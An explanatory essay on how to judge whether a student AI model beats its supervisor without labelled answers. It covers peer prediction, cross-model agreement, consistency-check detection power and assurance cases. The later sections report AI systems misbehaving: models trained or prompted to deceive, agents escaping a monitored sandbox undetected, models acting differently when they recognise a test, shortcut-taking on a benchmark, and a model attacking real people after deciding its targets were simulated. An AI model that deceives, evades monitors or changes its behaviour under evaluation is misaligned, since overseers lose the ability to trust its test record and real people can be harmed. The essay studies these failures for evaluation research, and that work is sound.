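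A second theorem allows different priors if the participants and experts are a random sample from one population and their beliefs vary only within set bounds. Honesty is then approximately the best policy in a large enough pool. With four possible answers and bounds that add up to 2, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that a participant gains at most 0.1 per question by lying. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

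Both theorems are about honesty, but an honest model can be wrong. For example, a model that believes the circle rotates three times is honest when it answers 3. The theorems also describe models that try to maximise the score, which ordinary language models have not learned to do.

Ranking only two models raises another problem, because mutual information is symmetric. A student's answers reveal exactly as much about its supervisor's answers as the supervisor's reveal about the student's. If the theorem's assumptions held perfectly, the two would earn the same score on every question, leaving aside rounds that pair a model with itself. A third participant can break the tie. Writing *I* for mutual information, the difference in their total expected scores is then

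$$I(\text{student}; \text{third model}) - I(\text{supervisor}; \text{third model})$$

The student ranks above its supervisor only if it has more in common with the third model. If the third model was trained on the same data as the supervisor, the supervisor could rank higher despite being less accurate.

### Experiments on honesty and accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested the method with models from 0.135 to 405 billion parameters on 37,079 questions from 85 domains. They used the labels only to measure the results.

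In the training experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 0.135 billion parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge did. It had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can restore suppressed abilities but not that it can add new ones.

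To test how well deception can be detected, Qiu and colleagues prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively. A model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

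The results varied with the pairing of models. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for Qwen2.5-7B on only 44%. Since an ideal expert would score two participants equally, the successes in these two-model tests must come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as the expert's limitations.

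Superiority depends on accuracy, so the more relevant test is whether higher scores go to correct answers. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness for answers by four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
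| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but that does not explain why the correlations turn negative. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The researchers recommend trying several experts on labeled tasks and keeping the best one, so the choice of expert depends on labels and on the new task resembling the labeled ones.

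The results are clearer when averaged over whole subjects. Larger Llama models usually scored higher than smaller ones. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a subject was 0.50 overall, but it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### The relabelling objection

Checks on negations cannot rank two models by accuracy because swapping every yes and no reverses that ranking without changing the results of the checks. Peer prediction has the same weakness. If every participant made this swap, the mutual information between their answers would be unchanged. A score based on mutual information that correctly ranked the student first before the swap would still rank it first afterward, even though the student would now be less accurate than its supervisor.

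No scoring formula can remove this problem. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that a mechanism without knowledge of the prior cannot always reward honest participants more than those who relabel their answers. Their proof compares two worlds. In one, everyone is honest. In the other, the distribution of true answers has its labels swapped, and everyone swaps them back when reporting. Any set of reports is equally likely in both worlds, so the mechanism must give the same rewards in both. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which uses a different score for language models, makes the same exception for relabelled answers.

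Kong and Schoenebeck reply that relabelling is unnatural, risky and no less work than telling the truth. This is a good reason to expect that people won't agree to do it for money. Complete relabelling is even less plausible when the expert is a language model, because it already takes "yes" to mean yes. But models can end up answering a different question from the intended one without agreeing to do so. If they all learned to answer with what people usually say instead of what is true, their answers would still predict one another well on questions where the two differ.

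### Collusion and knowledge that only one model has

The theorem covers the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four in which several participants were deceptive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. Results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. To check that the method does more than reward similarity to an honest majority, they also ran tests with participants from different model families and, separately, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weak experts still did well in these tests.

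A model also gets no credit for knowledge that has no connection to anyone else's answers. This matters for a student far ahead of its peers, because its advantage may lie in exactly what they don't know. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied pool of models, so that no model can be sure it alone knows something and collusion becomes harder. In their talk they called these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". A larger pool may encourage a student to reveal what it knows, but if the added models are all weaker, the student gets no extra credit for being right alone.

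### Agreement with a reference model

A simpler method ranks models by how often they agree with a reference model. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, prove that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy under three conditions:

- There are infinitely many questions.
- The reference model does better than random guessing.
- Its answers are independent of those of the models under comparison.

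For yes/no questions, let the student's accuracy be *a*, the supervisor's *b* and the reference's *r*. If their errors are independent, the student agrees with the reference on a share *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) of questions. Subtracting the same expression for the supervisor gives

$$\text{student's lead in agreement} = (a-b)(2r-1)$$

If the student is right on 90% of questions, the supervisor on 70% and the reference on 80%, the student agrees with the reference on 74% of questions and the supervisor does on 62%. The student's 20-point lead in accuracy becomes a 12-point lead in agreement. If the reference were right only 20% of the time, the student would trail by 12 points instead. The second condition therefore answers the relabelling objection by assumption, since relabelling the reference's answers would push its accuracy below chance.

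Independence is harder to satisfy. Even a mix of easy and hard questions can break it, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones. A tempting wrong answer, such as 3 in the SAT question, can also break it. The theorem's proof assumes that shared wrong answers are no more common than they would be by chance.

Yuan and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, from Baichuan-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, with seven sets of competition maths problems. With one model picked at random as the reference, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy averaged 0.28. Using every model as a reference and averaging the results raised the correlation to 0.87. Their full algorithm, which gives more weight to models that appear strong and discards those that appear weak, raised it to 0.97.

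These results show that mutual agreement can rank models very well without labels. However, the models differed greatly in ability, and wrong answers to maths problems coincide less often than wrong answers to yes/no questions because they can take many forms. The method also worked less well on harder problems. Yuan and colleagues recommend questions that are not obviously beyond the models, but a supervisor most needs help with questions beyond nearly all of them.

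### Shared errors in language models

Recent evidence suggests that models' errors are often far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Ranking these models by agreement with the majority would penalise the best one whenever it was right and most of the others were wrong.

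Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the errors of better models may not be more independent.

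Asking for separate predictions, as in the SAT example, does not reliably solve this. The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. If 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania but they predict on average that 92% will, the rule correctly chooses "no". The rule depends on a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five language models. On 35 difficult yes/no questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was correct 80% of the time. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu) tested this rule and several related ones on 871 code-review items. All were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote.

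Agreement between models is much better evidence of correctness when the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions by one model. Agreement among different models was the best method that did not use the correct answers, on every benchmark that was not already close to its ceiling. On one set of competition maths problems, it picked a correct solution whenever the 12 included one. The paper attributes this to the low correlation between the models' errors.

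### Which assumptions can be tested without labels

An observer can sometimes refute independence without knowing any correct answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, so independent models should agree only by chance. Some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35, which must come from shared habits. Models that pass this test may still share misconceptions about real questions.

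Changing the reference model also tests Yuan and colleagues' conditions. References that meet the conditions give the same ranking on a large enough set of questions, so conflicting rankings on such a set show that at least one reference fails them. Matching rankings are weaker evidence that the conditions hold, because the references may share a bias. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tries to correct for such biases by giving a group of dependent models roughly one vote in total. An observer can also refute the assumption of a common prior if two experts give different probabilities for the same answer.

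The observer cannot tell from answers alone whether the reference beats chance, because swapping every yes and no would leave all the agreement rates unchanged. A few labels are enough to check. If the reference answers at least 15 of 20 randomly chosen yes/no questions correctly, the observer can be fairly confident that it beats chance, because a model that was guessing would score that high only 2% of the time.

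If the reference's errors are independent of both models' errors, those 20 labels could replace many more. Suppose the student is right on 82% of yes/no questions and the supervisor on 80%. Confirming that lead directly with 95% confidence takes at least about 2,000 labels. With an independent reference that is 80% accurate, an observer could instead detect the lead by comparing how often each model agrees with the reference on about 6,000 unlabelled questions. This would statistically certify the student's superiority only if the errors are independent, which the tests above can refute but not confirm.

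## What a clean test record adds to a case for trusting the student

Agreement with other models is one reason to trust a student, and a long series of consistency checks without a violation is another. Such a record could mean that the student makes almost no errors, or that its errors never contradict each other. How strongly it supports the first explanation depends on *detection power*, the probability that a check exposes an error when there is one.

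When a yes/no question is paired with its exact negation, the check catches a faulty pair only if one answer is wrong, because two wrong answers are consistent with each other. Detection power is therefore the share of faulty pairs with only one wrong answer. Most faulty pairs will be of this kind if the student makes random mistakes, but a student that misunderstands the subject will often get both answers wrong.

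Software testers have the same problem when nobody can inspect every output. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that an automated judge can usually check only necessary conditions for a correct output, not sufficient ones. Such a judge therefore accepts some wrong outputs, and testers need to know how many before they can draw conclusions from a series of passes.

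### Weighing a clean run

Suppose a good student makes an error in 1% of question groups, a bad student makes one in 10%, and the check catches 30% of the faulty groups. The good student then fails 0.3% of checks and the bad student fails 3%. Their chances of passing 100 independent checks in a row are

$$(1-0.003)^{100} \approx 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-0.03)^{100} \approx 0.048$$

A clean run is about 16 times as likely from the good student, so by Bayes' rule it should multiply an observer's odds that the student is good by about 16. An observer who started at 50% should move to 94%, and one who started at 10% should move to about 63%.

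This calculation assumes that the check works equally well on both students. The next table leaves the good student unchanged and varies the check's power on the bad student's errors.

| Share of the bad student's faulty groups that the check catches | Bad student's chance of a clean run | What a clean run favours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.048 | The good student, by 16 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.37 | The good student, by 2 to 1 |
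| 3% | 0.74 | Neither |
| 0% | 1 | The bad student, by 1.35 to 1 |

In the last row, all the bad student's errors are self-consistent, so it never fails the test, while the good student occasionally does. A clean run favours whichever student contradicts itself less often, and a student's rate of contradiction is its error rate multiplied by the detection power. In this row, a longer clean run is therefore more misleading, and after 1,000 clean groups the record favours the bad student by about 20 to 1.

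The groups must also be independent. If the 100 groups were really 20 groups, each written in five wordings, and the wording never affected the result, a clean run would favour the good student by only 1.7 to 1, even at 30% power.

### Severe tests

Popper thought a theory deserves credit only if it has survived severe tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this idea into an account of statistical evidence, in which data support a claim only if the test would probably have turned out worse if the claim were false.

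By this standard, the same clean run can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. At 30% power, a student that errs in 10% of groups would fail at least one of 100 checks 95% of the time, so a clean run strongly supports the claim that the error rate is below 10%. A student that errs in 2% of groups would fail at least one check only 45% of the time, so the run only weakly supports the claim that the rate is below 2%. If the checks can't expose the student's errors, even a long clean run is not a severe test of its error rate.

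Severity does not require the observer to say how likely the student was to be good before the test. Researchers had proposed a similar measure for software. If every faulty program fails at least a share *h* of tests, the chance that a faulty one passes *T* tests is at most $(1-h)^T$, and they took 1 minus this bound as the confidence that a program is free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini object that this measure also ignores how likely the program was to be free of faults before testing, so two programs can score the same and deserve different amounts of trust.

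For example, suppose two teams each write a program, and both programs pass tests that a faulty program would pass 5% of the time. If half of the first team's programs are free of faults, its program now has a 95% chance of being fault-free. If only one in 100 of the second team's programs is free of faults, its program has a 17% chance. Severity describes how good the test was, so an observer deciding how far to trust the student also needs an estimate of how reliable the student was likely to be before the test.

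### From a clean record to superiority

To show that the student is better than its supervisor, an observer needs an upper bound on the student's error rate and a lower bound on the supervisor's. Consistency checks can help establish both.

Suppose the student answers 3,000 pairs of questions, drawn at random from the distribution of interest, without a violation. If its true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be only 5%, so the observer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This follows the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* independent trials without an event, the event's rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the check catches 30% of faulty pairs, then with the same confidence the student makes errors in at most 0.1%/0.3, or about 0.33%, of pairs.

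The supervisor answers the same pairs and contradicts itself in 60 of them, or 2%. Each contradiction proves at least one error, so this half of the argument needs no estimate of how often the check detects errors. Any errors it misses would only raise the supervisor's error rate. Allowing for sampling error, the observer can be 95% confident that the supervisor errs in at least 1.6% of pairs. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, and if they hold, the student errs in fewer pairs than the supervisor.

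Superiority is about wrong answers, and a faulty pair may contain two. The student therefore gives at most about 0.67 wrong answers per 100 pairs, while the supervisor gives at least 1.6, so the student has the lower error rate on this distribution. In general, let *k* be the number of questions in a group, *p* the detection power for the student's errors and *v* the minimum violation rate established for the supervisor. After *n* clean groups, the student is certified with the stated confidence if

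$$\frac{3k}{np} < v$$

With five questions per group instead of two, the left side would be 1.7% and the certificate would fail.

The student's record does not have to be perfect. Each violation only raises the limit on the student's error rate, so the student would still be ahead with one or two violations in the 3,000 pairs. With three, the certificate would fail.

The certificate depends mostly on the detection power. In this example, it holds for any power above about 12.5%. Below that, the student could have enough hidden errors to be worse than the supervisor.

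A certificate here also requires an assumption about power, because checks on negations alone can never provide a certificate. If the student answered every pair consistently, swapping every yes and no in its answers gives an admissible key, and under that key both answers in every pair are wrong. The check would catch none of these errors, so its power would be zero. Logic alone cannot rule out this key, but assuming a power of 30% does.

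### Planted errors

Researchers plant errors to test human judges, and the same method can measure how often a consistency check detects errors. This requires some known answers, because changing an answer without knowing whether it is right might correct it.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. The check always catches an error if the tester changes one answer in a consistent pair of negations, and never catches it if the tester changes both, so the estimated power can be 100% or zero depending on how the tester plants errors. Neither estimate measures how often the student's own errors come in matched pairs.

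Bertolino and Strigini think planted faults can represent real ones in small software procedures, but not in large systems, where many failures come from subtle causes such as a mismatch between two modules. Two faults may also hide each other. The faults of a very good program are especially hard to imitate, because nobody has seen the ones that remain. A tester faces the same difficulty with a student more capable than the tester.

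The student's real errors would be a better guide to the consistency check's detection power, but finding them in a good student takes many labels. If the student errs in one pair out of 300, a tester would have to label about 9,000 random pairs to find 30 faulty ones. With 30 faulty pairs, the tester could estimate a detection power of 30% only to within about 16 percentage points. Those 9,000 labels would also measure the student's error rate directly, so the tester would no longer need the check.

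Errors from an earlier model or an easier task take less work to collect, but a test's power to detect errors may fall as a system improves. Debugging tends to remove the most easily exposed faults first, as Bertolino and Strigini note, so the remaining ones are harder to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

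Recent tests of AI monitors show a similar decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In one experiment, agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

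The Mythos figure leaves out the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version without its safeguards. It also combines skill at escaping with skill at avoiding detection, so it doesn't directly measure detection power. But a tester who relied on the monitor's record against earlier models would have expected far fewer undetected escapes.

### Capture-recapture

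Two independent checkers can sometimes estimate the number of errors that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They tag one catch, release it and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a set of answers, another finds 24, and 12 of the errors are on both lists. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it finds errors at the same rate everywhere, its 24 errors are 40% of the total, so there are about 60. The general formula is

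$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

Together the checkers found 42 different errors, which leaves about 18 that neither found. The first checker found 12 of the 24 errors that the second found, so by the same reasoning its detection power is about 50%.

The method does not need a complete answer key, but the errors on the lists must be real and the checkers must find them independently. Independence is doubtful because an error that one checker finds is probably easy for the others to spot too. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

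Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each checker finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 40 errors, and they have about 19 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 84 errors, although there are 150. Errors that neither checker can detect have no effect on the estimate. The lists of 30, 24 and 12 would be the same if the answers also contained 100 self-consistent errors that both checkers always miss.

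When the record is clean, both lists are empty, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The tester then has to estimate detection power from the errors of another model, or of an earlier version of the student, and assume that the estimate holds for the current student.

### When the detection power comes from a proof

Some tests have a mathematically guaranteed chance of catching an error. For example, if a program wrongly answers that two graphs are not isomorphic, each round of Blum and Kannan's checker has at least a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, whatever other errors the program makes, because the answers to the checker's extra questions are already known.

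Most consistency checks on forecasts or medical judgments have no proof of this kind. Their detection power depends on what kinds of errors the student makes, so a tester has to estimate it from known errors or assume it.

### How much testing is enough

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power plants also have to decide what to conclude from tests without failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

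A comparison between a student and its supervisor can require much less testing. In the example above, 3,000 pairs were enough to separate error rates of about 0.33% and 1.6%. But the amount of testing needed grows quickly when the errors that matter are rare. If the supervisor makes a catastrophic error once in a million answers, a tester with 30% detection power would need a clean run of about ten million answers to show that the student makes fewer.

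Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also determine whether each answer is right, which can take far longer than running the program. Consistency checks make this step quick but accept some wrong answers.

Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, they derive that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of running a further *t* hours without one is

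$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run without failing has only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. Likewise, a student with 3,000 clean groups has about an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without a violation. This is compatible with the rule of three, since even a violation rate well below 0.1% will often produce a violation in 3,000 groups.

An observer can be more confident than a clean test record alone warrants only by starting with more confidence, which needs its own justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a program with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To conclude from a clean test that the program meets this target, they essentially have to believe that it does before the test begins.

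A good record for the training method could supply some of this initial confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time. If a training method produced a student better than its supervisor on all five earlier tasks, this probability is 6/7, or about 86%. Establishing those five successes would have required labels. The formula also assumes that the new task is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

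Any change to the student also restarts its test record. When software testers fix a fault, they start the final series of tests again, because the fix may have failed or caused a new fault. Training a student to remove a violation likewise produces a new model, whose error rate and detection power may both be different.

### Eliminating doubts in an assurance case

Engineers combine evidence of this kind in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has a desired property, or a safety case when that property is safety. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, propose a way to decide how much confidence such an argument deserves. Engineers list the reasons to doubt the claim and gain confidence by eliminating them, rather than by counting favourable evidence.

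Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, distinguishes a reason why the claim cannot be true from a reason why the evidence may be wrong. Another kind of doubt accepts the evidence but questions whether the claim follows from it. For the certificate based on 3,000 pairs, the main doubts would be:

| Doubt | What could eliminate it |
|---|---|
| The tested questions differ from those in actual use | Drawing the test questions at random from actual use |
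| The rule has exceptions, so some of the supervisor's 60 violations are not errors | Rechecking the 60 pairs, or using a stricter rule |
| Most of the student's errors are of a kind the check misses | Measuring detection power on errors like the student's |
| The student answers differently when it recognises a test | Tests that the student cannot distinguish from actual use |

Counting eliminated doubts would be misleading here. Even if three of the four were eliminated, the student could still be worse than its supervisor if detection power were unknown. The list of doubts may also be incomplete. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, note that people who judge a traditional assurance case are prone to confirmation bias, which is a reason to record doubts explicitly and investigate them.

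AI researchers have begun to write safety cases for advanced models. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. The last argument requires showing that the advisers' judgment deserves more trust than that of the people who would otherwise decide, which is the same problem as showing that a student is better than its supervisor.

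Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a structured argument about the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and assessments of abilities such as keeping secrets. It also covers red-teaming of the monitoring, which means deliberately trying to get problems past it. Red-teaming can reveal weak detection power, but the problems used, like planted errors, may not resemble natural failures. The document also addresses the risk that training contaminates the evidence, as happens when a developer trains a model to pass a check.

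Test results are only part of the case for trusting a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main basis for control. It recommends gradual release, continuous monitoring and repeated authorization, which would let evidence from actual use add to the test record or contradict it.

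### Students that recognise tests

The calculations so far assume that the student behaves the same way in tests and in use. AISI published evidence bearing on this assumption in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

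A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in an evaluation. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

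*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempted models to take an improper shortcut. The related model Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

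Taking shortcuts is different from giving wrong answers, but a similar gap between error rates in tests and in use would invalidate the certificate described above. If the student made five times as many errors in use as in tests, the upper limit of 0.33% faulty pairs would become 1.7%, above the supervisor's established minimum of 1.6%.

Models can also do worse in tests than in actual use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in actual use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. So a tester who knows that a model recognises tests still has to find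 out whether its test results are better or worse than its behaviour in actual use.

Bad results remain informative even when the model reasons that a situation is not real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at AISI, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

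Consistency checks need no labels, so developers can apply them to questions that users have already asked, which most tests don't allow. A developer could take the student's answer to a real question and later ask the negated question in a separate conversation. Because the first answer came from actual use, the student could not have prepared it for a test. If the student recognised the second question as a test and answered it more carefully, it would be more likely to contradict a careless first answer, which the check would record as a violation.
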